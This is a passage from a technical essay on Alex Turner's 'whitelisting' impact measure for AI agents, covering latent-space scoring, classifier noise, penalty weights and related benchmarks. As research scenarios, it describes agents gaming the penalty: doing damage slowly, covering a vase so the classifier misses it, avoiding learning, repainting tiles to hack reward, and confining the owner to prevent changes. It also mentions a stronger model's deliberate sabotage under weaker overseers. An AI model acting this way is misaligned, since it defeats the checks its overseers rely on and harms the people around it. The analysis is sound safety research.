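Transitive closure can also supply most of the 20 entries that a robot needs for repainting tiles in five colors. If the recordings show five repaintings that form a ring (red to blue, blue to yellow, yellow to green, green to white, white to red), the closure supplies the other 15.

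But the same program would also process recordings of a traffic light. These show red → green, green → amber and amber → red, which also form a ring, so the closure adds all three reverses. One of them, green → red, gives drivers no time to stop.

This is a sharper version of Shah's objection about traffic lights. Drivers act on the color of a light, while nobody acts on the color of a tile, but the entries don't show this difference. Turner wasn't sure how big a problem this would be.

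The designer can solve this by hand, declaring tile colors interchangeable but not traffic light colors. That may be practical for a robot with a narrow job. It also means that a person has approved the extra entries, since the recordings couldn't justify them.

### Measuring how similar two changes are

Turner considered classes a rough approximation to what he was after, and proposed a second version without them. It places each object at a point in a latent space, a learned map on which similar objects should lie close together. The program records the start and end points of every change in the trusted data. A new change, from z₁ to z₂, then gets a score according to how far it is from the nearest recorded one:

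D(z₁ → z₂) = min [ d(z₁, s) + d(z₂, e) ]

The minimum runs over all recorded changes s → e, and d is straight-line distance. Both s and e must come from the same recorded change. Otherwise, wheat → flour and log → ash would together permit wheat → ash.

Suppose the map has two dimensions and the list holds one change, (0,0) → (3,0), which represents somebody slicing a carrot. If the robot slices a parsnip, which moves on the map from (0,1) to (3,1), the starting points are 1 apart and so are the end points, so the score is 2. If the robot leaves a carrot alone, the carrot stays at (0,0). Its starting point matches, but its end point is 3 away from (3,0), so the score is 3. An untouched sofa at (10,10) scores 26.3. The formula therefore penalizes the robot more for leaving either object alone than for slicing the parsnip.

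So the formula needs an exemption for objects that don't change. A simple rule that they score 0 would work badly with real sensors, because a carrot that seemed to move by 0.01 would jump from 0 to about 3. Turner's suggestion that readers picture the recorded changes as one-way wormholes points to something better. A traveler on the map can walk from z₁ to z₂ and pay for the distance. Or the traveler can walk to the mouth of a wormhole, pass through it free of charge, and walk on from the other end. The score is the cheaper of the two:

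min [ d(z₁, z₂), D(z₁ → z₂) ]

This also fits Turner's starting assumption that any movement in the latent space is undesirable unless the trusted data show otherwise. With the same recorded change, the two formulas give:

| Change | Turner's formula | Walking or one wormhole |
|---|---|---|
| Carrot sliced, (0,0) → (3,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Parsnip sliced, (0,1) → (3,1) | 2 | 2 |
| Slicing undone, (3,0) → (0,0) | 6 | 3 |
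| Carrot left alone at (0,0) | 3 | 0 |
| Sofa left alone at (10,10) | 26.3 | 0 |

Direction still matters in the second column of scores, since slicing the carrot costs nothing and the reverse costs 3.

Turner conceded that transitive closure is trickier in a latent space, where the end of one recorded change will rarely be exactly the start of another. For example, suppose a second recorded change is (3,1) → (6,1) and an object goes from (0,0) to (6,1). With one wormhole, the score is about 3.2. With both, the traveler walks only from (3,0) to (3,1), so the score is 1. If the program allows one wormhole per change, the agent can cut its penalty from 3.2 to 1 by making the change in two steps. Allowing chains removes that incentive, because the score is then already as low as any series of steps could make it. But each new wormhole can shorten routes throughout the space, so penalties tend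 to shrink as recordings accumulate.

This version is attractive partly because it can place an object in the latent space even if the object has no class. Turner expected a rich enough latent space to register unknown objects and their changes, but said this would need testing. Xue and colleagues offer a little support. They gave their system frames of unfamiliar foods before a change, and it searched for the most similar frame of a familiar food after a change. In the examples they show, the closest match resembled what the unfamiliar food was about to become.

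Accidents in the trusted data do more damage on the map than on a list of classes, because one accident also lowers the score for similar ones. Listing glass → shards doesn't permit breaking a vase. But suppose, for example, that a glass and a vase lie 1 apart on the map and their shards lie 0.5 apart. One broken glass in the trusted data then brings the score for breaking a vase down to 1.5.

The map doesn't resolve the problem of the tiles and the traffic light either. Suppose a tile's two colors are 1 apart on the map, a light's two colors are also 1 apart, and one change is recorded for each. By Turner's formula, repainting the tile in its old color scores 2, and so does turning the green light back to red. A designer could train the map so that distances reflect how much people would mind a change, but would then need data about what people mind. Turner wasn't sure that the distances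 would match people's sense of similarity, though he thought they could be made to. A commenter replied that people disagree, for example about graffiti, which some consider art and others vandalism.

A list of points is also much harder to check than a list of names, because anyone can read glass → shards and object to it, but can't tell what change a pair of coordinates represents. Turner mentioned "generative previews" in connection with the latent space, presumably meaning that points could be turned back into pictures. A designer could then look at changes that score close to zero and see whether a broken vase is among them.

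## Computing the penalty when the classifier is unsure

A program has to turn each change in the classifier's estimates into a penalty. Suppose the estimates for an object go from 0.8 vase and 0.2 shards to 0.1 vase and 0.9 shards. A probability of 0.7 has moved from vase to shards, a change that isn't on the whitelist, so the penalty is 0.7 × λ, or 7 points if the penalty weight λ is 10.

The penalty for the same damage is smaller when the robot has a poor view of it. If the view were blurred and the classifier shifted only 0.3 of its probability from vase to shards, the penalty would be 3 points. In the example of the robot with the box, going around the vase loses 2 points more than taking the straight route, so the robot scores higher by breaking the vase whenever the shift is below 0.2.

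### When several classes gain and lose

With more than two classes, the estimates may not show which transition the probability moved along. Suppose a kitchen robot has a poor view of a yellow block, which then changes (again an illustration):

| | Butter | Cheese | Melted butter | Grated cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The probability of butter has fallen by 0.4 and that of cheese by 0.2, while the probabilities of melted butter and grated cheese have each risen by 0.3. The whitelist contains only butter → melted butter and cheese → grated cheese. The program has to decide how much of the 0.6 moved along those two transitions, which can't be determined from the table.

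One rule is proportional sharing, in which each losing class divides its loss among the gaining classes according to how much they gained. Butter then gives 0.2 to each of the two, and cheese gives 0.1 to each. That puts 0.2 on butter → grated cheese and 0.1 on cheese → melted butter, for a penalty of 0.3. A lenient rule sends as much as possible along allowed transitions, which leaves only 0.1 to penalize. A strict rule does the reverse:

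| Rule | Allowed | Penalized | Points lost if λ is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Proportional | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Strict | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

It is unclear which rule Turner's experiment used, because his post doesn't give it. The post leaves out some details for brevity and links to a paper and code, but neither now turns up in a web search.

The choice matters only when at least two classes lose probability and at least two gain it. If only one class gains, such as "shards", all the lost probability must go to that class. The choice will therefore seldom matter when the classifier is confident.

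The lenient rule can hide real damage, even though it looks fairest to the robot with the butter. Suppose a robot packing up a house is allowed to wrap vases and smash bottles for recycling, and it has an object that is equally likely to be a vase or a bottle. Afterward, the classifier has a poor view and assigns 0.5 to wrapped vase and 0.5 to shards. The lenient rule counts any vase as wrapped and any bottle as smashed, so the penalty is zero even if the robot smashed a vase. Proportional sharing gives a penalty of 0.5.

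The agent would do better to estimate the before and after classes together, with one probability for "butter before, melted butter after", another for "butter before, grated cheese after", and so on. A heap of grated cheese is strong evidence that the original block was cheese, so the agent would assign almost no probability to butter → grated cheese. A classifier that labels each frame separately can't provide these joint probabilities.

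### Flicker and slow damage

A classifier's estimates also vary when nothing has happened, because the light and the robot's viewing angle change. Without a correction, this flicker can make the penalty favor the more damaging route. The robot with the box earns 15 points on the straight route and 13 on the way round, before any penalty. Suppose the room holds 20 objects, and at every step each object's estimates shift by 0.05 along unlisted transitions. That adds up to 1 unit per step, as much as a broken vase. With λ at 10, the straight route takes 5 steps and scores 15 − 50 − 10 = −45. The way round takes 7 steps and scores 13 − 70 = −57. The robot therefore takes the straight route and breaks the vase, because the shorter route incurs less penalty for flicker.

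Turner reduced each penalty according to the probability that the shift was noise, and in his grid worlds the agent coped with moderate noise. A simple version multiplies the shift by the probability that the change is real. Suppose noise produces a shift of about 0.05 in half of all frames, while a real change produces a shift of that size in 1 frame out of 1,000. Such a shift has a 0.2% chance of being real, so its penalty falls from 0.05 to 0.0001. If noise produces a shift of 0.7 in only 1 frame out of 100,000, and a real change still produces one in 1 out of 1,000, the shift is 99% likely to be real, so its penalty falls only from 0.7 to 0.69.

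The discount creates a loophole, which Turner pointed out. If an object loses 0.05 in each of 14 steps, it loses 0.7 in total, but the penalties add up to only 0.0014, about a five-hundredth of the penalty for a sudden change of the same size. Without the discount, the two penalties would be equal. A robot can't easily break a vase slowly, but it can wear through a carpet or let a tap drip onto a wooden floor. It can learn to do this without trying to cheat, because training favors plans that score well, and plans that do damage gradually score better than plans that do it suddenly.

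Turner thought the problem would disappear if the estimates had no noise, since "presumably, an advanced agent keeps its epistemic house in order." That may be true, but he was most confident about whitelisting for short- and medium-term systems, the ones likely to have noisy classifiers.

A designer could also compare averages over longer periods. If the errors in different frames are independent, the average of 100 frames has a tenth of the noise of a single frame, so a slow decline over a week would stand out. But errors from the same bad lighting aren't independent, and averaging won't remove them. Long comparisons also pick up changes the robot didn't cause, such as curtains fading in the sun. And an agent could still avoid the penalty by doing damage more slowly than the longest comparison can detect.

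### Damage the classifier misses

The classifier can also make the opposite mistake and take a cracked vase for a whole one. Almost no probability then moves between classes, so the penalty is close to zero and raising λ doesn't help.

Ukai and colleagues measured how well models notice such differences, using pairs of video frames that show the same object in two states. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did best of the eight models they tested. It chose the right description of the change 61.4% of the time from two options and 45.1% of the time from four, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. It answered every question correctly for 10.9% of the pairs. This figure was 15.8% when the two frames differed significantly and 3.2% when they differed slightly. It was 17.4% for changes of position and 5.6% for changes of function, such as whether a light is on.

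Ukai and colleagues built a training set of 13 million descriptions, mostly with GPT-4o, and used it to further train an open model, Qwen2.5-VL. This raised the share of pairs the model got entirely right only slightly, from 5.5% to 7.2%.

In most of the errors in matching images with descriptions (92.7%), the model gave the same answer for both images, for example calling both the open cabinet and the closed one "open". A program that looked only at the most probable class would record no change. But the probabilities behind the answers often differed in the right direction. Ukai and colleagues required Qwen2.5-VL's answers for the two images to be different, and used the model's probabilities to decide which image got which answer. It then labeled 73.8% of the pairs correctly, compared with 18.3% before, although guessing would get 50% under the new rule.

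Turner's design has the advantage of penalizing shifts in probability even when the most probable class stays the same. If a robot cracks a vase, its classifier might still label the object a vase, but with a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the robot would incur a small penalty. Unfortunately, the noise discount removes small shifts like this one.

Models also detect changes that did not happen. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tests models on conservation, the principle that a quantity can stay the same while its appearance changes, as when somebody pours water into a taller glass. The models consistently failed on all four quantities tested. A whitelisting robot with this weakness might incur a penalty for a change that never took place, although the paper leaves open whether the weakness affects planning or handling objects.

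### Attaching the change to the right object

The penalty depends on both what happened and which object changed. *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* tests whether systems can identify both, using 97 videos with 302 changes in which objects come apart or go together, such as a memory card going into a camera. The paper's own system, ATLAS, did best overall. It got the time, objects and description all right for 36.1% of the changes, and 48.2% of the changes it reported were right on all three.

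GPT-4.1, a general model given frames from the videos, found 65.2% of the changes at the right time, against 57.9% for ATLAS, and named the action correctly in 90.4% of the changes it found. But when the researchers combined it with a program that outlines objects from a description, the pair found both the right time and the right objects for only 15.6% of the changes. A whitelisting robot built this way might detect that something had broken and then change the probability for the wrong object.

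ATLAS uses a language model to check each suspected change, which involves much the same trade-off as Turner's noise discount. The check raised the share of reported changes with the right timing from 64.6% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of real changes that ATLAS found from 62.9% to 57.9%. The designer of a robot that handles fragile things might prefer to leave out the check and accept more false alarms, provided they don't swamp the penalty as the flicker did.

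ATLAS also detects changes by looking for regions that newly appear, such as the pieces of a shattered vase, when it plays the video forward or backward. It therefore misses some changes that produce no new region, as may happen when a plant wilts in its pot.

### When the agent looks away

A robot can't always watch every object, so the program needs a rule for objects that leave its view. It could move them to a class called "absent", but then the robot would get a penalty whenever it turned its head. It could also keep the last estimate. If the classifier gave an object a 0.8 probability of being a vase when the robot turned away, the estimate would stay at 0.8, and the robot would get no penalty for damage it never looked at.

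The robot would also receive no penalty when it looked back, if it took the shards for a new object. It would register that the vase had left its view, but not that the vase had become shards. Turner wrote that to avoid this, the agent has to understand that objects continue to exist and affect their surroundings while it isn't observing them.

ATLAS uses position to tell a changed object from a new one. When a region appears partway through a video, the system traces it back a short time. If the region overlaps an object that was already there, the system treats it as a possible product of that object, and otherwise as something that has come into view. This should work for a vase that breaks where it stands while the robot is watching. It would probably fail for a vase that falls off a shelf while the robot is facing away, because the shards lie on the floor, where there was no vase before.

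Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, tested whether models can follow a state through a whole video. They used 834 clips and 1,500 questions that no one could answer from a single frame, such as where a marked cube ends up after several moves, some hidden. People scored 90.5%, while the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.4%, modestly above the score from always giving the most common answer. Newer models may do better.

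When Yu and colleagues described the events of some simple clips in words, the strongest models answered almost perfectly, so reasoning was not the models' main weakness. With the videos themselves, they did little better than chance, and worse as the clips got longer. Slowing the videos down barely helped, so the models weren't just missing brief events between sampled frames. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro reason for longer didn't help either; it scored 43.9%. The models sometimes misread an event, confused similar objects, or recognized an event but didn't update the result. A robot that confuses two similar vases could attribute a change to the wrong one, and a robot that fails to update would miss the change.

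An agent could predict what happens to the objects it can't see instead of keeping the last estimate. It would need a world model, a learned program that predicts how a situation develops. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested video models of this kind on 225 tasks. In each task, the model had to generate a video in which a process starts, such as a match burning or water filling a cup. The process is then hidden by a piece of cardboard, darkness, or the camera turning away, and later comes back into view.

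The best model, Google's Veo 3, continued the hidden process correctly in 8.7% of the cases where it had followed the instructions. In a comparison using Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, the process moved forward at all in 84.6% of cases when it stayed in view and 17.4% when hidden. In one example, an air mattress with an open valve stopped deflating when the lights went out. Ma and colleagues also found that models with a built-in memory of the scene were more likely to leave it frozen.

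If a robot used such a model to plan, it would predict no harm from leaving a bath running and closing the door, so the plan would carry no penalty. However, nobody designed these video-generation models to estimate damage. An agent that tracks a list of separate objects might do better.

Whitelisting also needs the kind of prediction that these models make less reliably. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) reports that three models brought an object back in 58% to 73% of clips after the camera had turned away and returned. They did this more reliably when the object had moved than when it had changed on the spot, for example by folding or tipping over. Turner's agent is allowed to move objects freely, so it has little need to predict where they end up, but it does need to predict whether they are still intact.

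### Penalizing the agent for learning

Even accurate observations can incur a penalty. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that penalizing shifts in probability gives the agent a reason to learn as little as possible. Suppose an object in a dark corner is equally likely to be a vase or a bucket. The robot switches on a lamp, and the probability of vase rises to 0.95. This counts as a shift of 0.45 along bucket → vase, which isn't on the whitelist, so the robot loses 4.5 points when λ is 10, even though only its knowledge has changed. It would score better by leaving the lamp off, but would then have to carry the box past the corner without knowing what was there.

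Turner replied that he had noticed this too, but saw it as part of the wider problem of making agents want to learn what the world is like and so avoid wireheading. An agent wireheads when it raises its score by interfering with its own inputs or reward instead of doing its task. Turner also thought that the way the penalty is combined with the task reward could prevent odd interactions between the two.

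The first part of this reply isn't very convincing. A robot with an ordinary task reward usually has some reason to switch on the lamp, because better information helps it earn more reward. The whitelisting penalty gives it a reason not to, so the problem is at least partly due to whitelisting.

Estimating the earlier and later classes together, as in the case of the butter and cheese, would remove much of the problem. When the lamp comes on, the robot concludes that the object was a vase before and is a vase now, so no probability moves between classes. But if the robot breaks a vase that it has hardly looked at, it may conclude that the vase was probably broken already, and so avoid much of the penalty. This would give it a reason not to look closely at things before it bumps into them.

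Demski also suspected a loophole in some versions of the idea. If an agent is already confident that it will knock over the vase, then doing so doesn't change its beliefs, so it incurs no penalty. Turner said he didn't follow, because his agent compares its estimate of an object at one time step with its estimate at the next, regardless of what it expected. This comparison closes the loophole, because the estimate still changes from vase to shards when the vase breaks, even if the agent knew it would. The loophole would reopen if the penalty instead measured surprise, the gap between what the agent expected to see and what it saw.

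### Exploiting the classifier

Turner worried that an intelligent agent could pursue its goal without restraint and avoid the penalty by exploiting technicalities of object recognition. The penalty depends on the classifier's output, so the agent can reduce it either by doing less damage or by making the damage harder to recognize.

Suppose a robot is about to knock a vase off a table, which would lose it 9 points. It could first throw a cloth over the vase, which takes one step and loses it 1 point. If the classifier then detects only a cloth before and after the fall, the robot saves 8 points. Switching off the light could have a similar result. A simple learner would probably have to find such a trick by chance, but a more capable agent could work it out from what it knows about the classifier.

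Improving the classifier removes some of these tricks, but the robot still has an incentive to look for others. A designer could calculate the penalty from a fixed camera that the robot can't reach. This would solve the problem of the robot looking away, but not the problem of the cloth. An agent that can rewrite its own program might also interfere with the calculation, and Turner was unsure where in such an agent the designer should attach it.

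## Training the agent and testing it

The agent trains on the task reward minus λ times the penalty, so the designer has to choose λ before training starts. If λ is too low, the robot breaks the vase, and if λ is too high, the robot may not do its task.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Suppose that going round the vase loses the robot 2 points, and that breaking it shifts 0.7 of the classifier's probability from vase to shards. The robot goes round only if 0.7 × λ is more than 2, so λ must exceed 2.86. All the figures for λ in this part are illustrative.

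The upper limit on λ comes from gaps in the whitelist. Suppose the job requires a change that nobody recorded, which also shifts by 0.7, and the task is worth 10 points. The robot scores best by doing nothing if the penalty, 0.7 × λ, is more than 10, so λ must stay below about 14.3.

A weaker classifier narrows this range. If it registers a shift of only 0.3 when the vase breaks, λ must exceed 6.67. If it registers less than 0.14, no value of λ both protects the vase and lets the agent finish the job. The lower limit also rises when the detour loses the agent more points. In a room where it loses 5 points instead of 2, the limit is 7.14 even with the better classifier, so a value that worked in the test room may be too low in another.

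Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for each of their own penalties by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 in each environment and keeping the one with the best average on a performance score hidden from the agent. That was enough to show that a good value existed. This method wouldn't help much in a real house, because a designer who had such a score could train the robot on it directly.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) suggest the more practical method of lowering λ until the agent starts doing its job. They were testing a later impact measure that penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. When λ was too small, side effects appeared, and when it was above 1, the agent never reached its goal. The limit was 1 because they had scaled the penalty so that reaching the goal earned 1 − λ, but a whitelist penalty has no such natural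 scale.

Lowering λ from a high value still seems better than raising it from zero. In the illustration, a robot that stays idle at λ = 20 starts working at 14, where it goes round the vase even if the classifier registers a shift of only 0.15. A designer who raised λ until the robot spared the test vase might stop at 3, and the robot would break the next vase it saw in poor light. But if the whitelist contains every change the job needs, the robot may work at any λ, so the designer can't use this method to decide where to stop.

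### Learning to avoid the penalty

Turner's agent used Q-learning, one of the simplest methods in reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which is its estimate of the total reward that will follow. After every step, it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

r is the reward just received, with the penalty already subtracted, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. The step size η sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. If λ is 10, the reward for a step that breaks the vase is −1 − 7 = −8. This lowers the estimate for that step and, over many attempts, the estimates for the steps leading up to it.

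This kind of agent has to break some vases before it learns to avoid breaking them. Krakovna and colleagues' agents, for example, started with random actions and phased them out over 9,000 attempts. Turner did not claim that training would be safe, though he expected an agent with some foresight to learn to avoid changes that weren't on the whitelist. A household robot's designer would therefore want to do most of the training in simulation.

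### The grid-world experiment

The only experiment in Turner's post compared an ordinary Q-learning agent with one that had a whitelist. Turner generated 100 random grid worlds, none larger than 5 × 5 squares, and rewarded both agents for reaching a goal square as quickly as possible. Breaking things did not affect the task reward.

The program simulated a classifier instead of using a camera. It drew the classifier's confidence in each object's true class from a bell curve centered on 0.8. Turner varied the curve's spread (standard deviation) from 0 to 0.175 in steps of 0.025, and the whitelisting agent corrected statistically for the noise.

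The ordinary agent always reached the goal but broke over 80 objects at every amount of noise, while the whitelisting agent broke almost none. With moderate noise, the whitelisting agent finished every level without a side effect, but as the noise increased it failed up to about 10 of the 100 levels.

Noise mostly made the agent fail its task rather than break things, which is preferable. This is plausibly because false alarms made harmless routes look harmful. The noise was fairly mild, though. At a spread of 0.1, confidence in the true class falls below one half in roughly 1 in 700 readings, and at 0.175 in about 1 in 20.

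The experiment shows only that the penalty can steer a simple learner around objects when the classifier is usually right. The sample of 100 worlds is also small. An agent that broke nothing in all of them could still break something in about 3% of worlds of the same kind.

The experiment did not test the harder parts of the proposal. Its simulated errors were scattered around the right answer, while real models often make the same mistake about an object before and after it changes. Turner said in the discussion that he had simplified the problem by assuming a friendly ontology, meaning that the agent's objects and classes already suited the purpose. The agent also did not have to cope with a whitelist learned from messy recordings, or with people changing things around it.

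The worlds were also tiny. A 5 × 5 grid with five breakable objects has at most 25 × 2⁵ = 800 combinations of the agent's position and what is broken, few enough to store their values in a table. A house has far too many, so a household robot would have to estimate the values with a neural network, which could get them wrong in states the robot had never visited.

Demski raised another problem that a short test can miss. If the penalty covers only the immediate effects of an action, the agent receives no penalty when vases fall over after it completes the course. For instance, a robot could leave a vase balanced on the edge of a shelf, reach its goal and end the attempt before the vase fell. A better test would keep the simulation running for a while after the agent finished and count any later damage.

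### Painting the tiles

λ must also be large enough for the penalty to stop the agent with the blue spray paint from painting its own path to the goal. Suppose the existing blue path takes 9 steps, while a straight route takes 5 but crosses 3 red tiles. If painting a tile takes one step, the straight route takes 8 steps, so an ordinary agent paints. If each painted tile shifts 0.7 from red to blue and λ is 10, painting saves one step, worth 1 point, but adds a 21-point penalty, so the whitelisting agent takes the existing path.

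The protection depends on how much the agent would gain by cheating. If the blue path took 40 steps, painting would save 32 points, and the agent would paint despite the penalty.

Whether whitelisting prevents cheating also depends on how the agent cheats. If the tiles were loose, the agent could pick up blue ones and lay them along the straight route. Every tile would keep its class and its color, so the penalty would be zero. Turner claimed only that whitelisting resists some kinds of reward hacking, which means collecting reward in ways the designer didn't intend.

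### Baking bread and pushing a box

A fuller test should check that the agent still makes the irreversible changes its job requires. In one standard case, a variant of the omelette example, the agent has some wheat and must make bread. Grinding the wheat is irreversible, but an agent that refuses to do it can't make the bread.

A whitelisting agent passes easily if the list contains wheat → flour, flour → dough and dough → bread, since none of these then carries a penalty. The test becomes more informative when the designer removes entries. Baking also dirties a bowl and empties a sack, so a short list could easily lack several necessary changes. If each shifts 0.7 and the bread is worth 10 points, the upper limit on λ falls quickly:

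| Necessary changes missing | λ must stay below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.9 |

If there is also a vase in the kitchen, λ still has to exceed 2.86 with the better classifier and 6.67 with the weaker one. The designer can find a suitable value with up to four entries missing if the agent uses the better classifier, but three missing entries are too many with the weaker one.

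The box-pushing test is harder for a whitelist. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) put a box between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. If it takes the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. A slightly longer route lets it push the box to the right, where it can push it back. A hidden performance score also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep-learning agents for a million steps each. Both learned to earn a high visible reward, but neither took account of whether the box could be moved back.

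An agent with Turner's whitelist would probably do the same, because a box in a corner is still classified as a box. The designer could add classes for movable and stuck boxes and leave movable box → stuck box off the list, but only after noticing that boxes get stuck. Even then, the whitelist could not count a corner twice as much as a wall, since either change would move about one unit of probability.

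Other impact measures pass this test without anyone having to describe a stuck box. Krakovna and colleagues' measure of lost reachability performed nearly optimally, because a box in a corner puts many future states out of reach. In a version of the same puzzle, Turner and colleagues found in 2019 that preserving the agent's ability to pursue just five randomly generated goals was enough. These results count against whitelisting in a world of this size. The comparison is less clear in larger worlds, because Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability between every pair of states, which they say is impractical beyond grid worlds.

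The full set of standard tests also includes one with a diner's sushi and one with a vase on a conveyor belt, to check whether the agent interferes with events it didn't start or undoes its own good work. But Leike and colleagues point out that such tests can reveal a problem without proving that there isn't one. They also warn that designing an agent by looking at the hidden scores would not count as progress, and that people shouldn't give feedback on its behavior in the test environments. For whitelisting, this means keeping recordings of the test rooms out of the trusted data.

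*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a similar test for language-model agents that use software tools. Its benchmark, SABENCH, gives each task an explicit set of authorized changes and counts any write outside that set as collateral damage. It reports this damage separately for runs in which the agent completed the task. The same separate count would be a useful addition to Turner's experiment, because an agent that stands still breaks nothing, so it could look safe even though it failed the task.

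SABENCH also counts writes during the run, whereas some earlier benchmarks compare only the final state of a database. An agent that deleted a file and then restored it could pass those benchmarks but not SABENCH, much as Turner's robot is still penalized for breaking a vase that it later mends. A whitelist is easier to apply in software because a log records exactly what the agent wrote, so no classifier is needed to infer it.

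### Adjusting the weight during use

Instead of fixing λ before deployment, a designer could let it change with the agent's record. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this for agents that choose among a few candidate actions. One candidate is always a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score every candidate, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the default. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times this penalty. The system then observes how bad the result was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates the weight:

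λ ← λ + η (loss − α)

Here η is again a step size, and α is the average loss the designer will accept. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful one, so λ holds steady when 1 action in 20 does harm.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over n steps is at most

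α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is a weight at which the agent always chooses the default. The result assumes that the default never causes a loss and that every other action carries some penalty. It needs no assumption about which situations come up, and holds even if an opponent chooses them. But it is a weak guarantee at first. With λ₀ = 0, λ* = 3, η = 0.1 and a target of 5%, the bound is 36% after 100 steps and 5.3% after 10,000.

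They also show how the weight λ depends on the overseers. If a harmful action is at most B points better than the default and its penalty is always at least κ, setting λ to B/κ is enough to prevent it. The same rule applies to the vase, where B is the 2 points lost by taking the detour and κ is the classifier's shift. This gives a λ of 2.86 for a shift of 0.7 and 6.67 for a shift of 0.3.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two of the games, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. An action counted as a violation only to the extent that it broke more rules than the least harmful option available. The figures are averages over 10 runs of 100 steps:

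| | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful option | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates came fairly close to the targets, much closer than the guarantee requires after only 100 steps. In the first game, the 15% target cut violations by about 40% without clearly reducing the reward, but in the second it reduced the reward by about a fifth. Sonnet 4.5 also judged which actions were violations, so the test doesn't show what happens when the feedback is badly wrong. In a separate coding test, weaker overseers kept a stronger agent's deliberate sabotage close to the chosen rates.

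A grid-world experiment compared the method with a fixed weight λ. An agent crossed a 10 × 12 grid where animals were common in summer and scarce in winter, and it did harm whenever it entered an occupied square. The agent with the adjustable weight earned more reward than the one with the fixed weight (70 against 62) at nearly the same violation rate (22.9% against 22.5%).

In two 70-step examples, the adjustable agent did less harm in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), for a slightly higher total (116 against 107). Its loss recorded only whether an action harmed any animals, so the method controlled how often harm occurred but not how much.

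Overman and Bayati did not test a whitelist, but their rule could set its λ. The loss would have to come from a source other than the classifier, such as the owner's reports of breakages, because if the classifier supplied the loss and missed a broken vase, λ would go down. The agent would also have to respond to a changing λ. Turner's Q-learner would need retraining after each change because its estimates are built on one value of λ.

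The rule raises λ only after damage occurs, so it suits small, frequent accidents better than large, rare ones. Overman and Bayati say it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. In a house with one valuable vase, λ would rise only after the robot had broken it.

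## Deciding which changes the agent answers for

Suppose a robot is folding laundry while its owner eats sushi in the next room (all figures for this robot are invented). Nobody in the trusted data ate sushi, so sushi → eaten isn't on the whitelist. When the owner finishes lunch, 0.7 of the classifier's probability moves from sushi to eaten, and with λ at 10 the robot loses 7 points. Taking the plate away beforehand would need 3 steps and lose the robot 1 point per step. The robot therefore scores 4 points higher by taking the plate away than by letting its owner eat.

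This happens because Turner's penalty depends only on the states before and after a step, and neither state records who caused the change.

In the grid-world version of this test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a hungry person, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. The agent needs the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way. When the researchers penalized the agent if states became harder to reach than they were at the start, it knocked the sushi off, because states with uneaten sushi can't be reached once the person eats it. When the penalty instead compared reachability with a world where the agent had done nothing, the agent left the sushi alone.

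Adding entries like sushi → eaten to the whitelist would mean listing every change that people and nature cause around the robot, such as candles burning down and milk going sour, as well as the changes laundry requires. Each entry would also permit the robot to cause that change itself. If the owner sometimes burns old letters and the designer lists letter → ash, the robot is allowed to burn letters too.

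### Freezing things in place

Turner admitted that whitelisting agents are clingy, meaning that they have a reason to prevent other people's changes as well as their own. He thought the method was close to right for an agent alone in its environment. Clinginess becomes a problem when there are other people whose freedom to act matters.

The easiest way for the robot to prevent unlisted changes may be to put things into protective stasis before doing the task. It might put a vase in a padded box, for example. People are a bigger source of penalties. If the owner makes 5 unlisted changes a day, the robot loses 35 points a day, and it might need only 2 steps to lock the owner in a bedroom. The confinement itself carries no penalty, because the owner is still a person.

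Turner found some comfort in thinking that a whitelisting agent shouldn't want to take people apart for their atoms, since that change wouldn't be on the list. But this doesn't rule out stasis, which keeps people intact. He also thought the problem might not arise if the agent's goals were nearly right and the penalty were properly scaled. In the laundry example, the range of suitable scales is narrow. The robot leaves the sushi alone if λ is below 4.29, and it spares the vase in the earlier box-moving example only if λ is above 2.86. If the plate were 2 steps away instead of 3, no value of λ would do both.

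One commenter wasn't sure that stasis would follow, because freezing people is itself a large effect, which an impact measure could penalize. That seems right for measures that count lost options, but a whitelist counts only changes in an object's class. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset.
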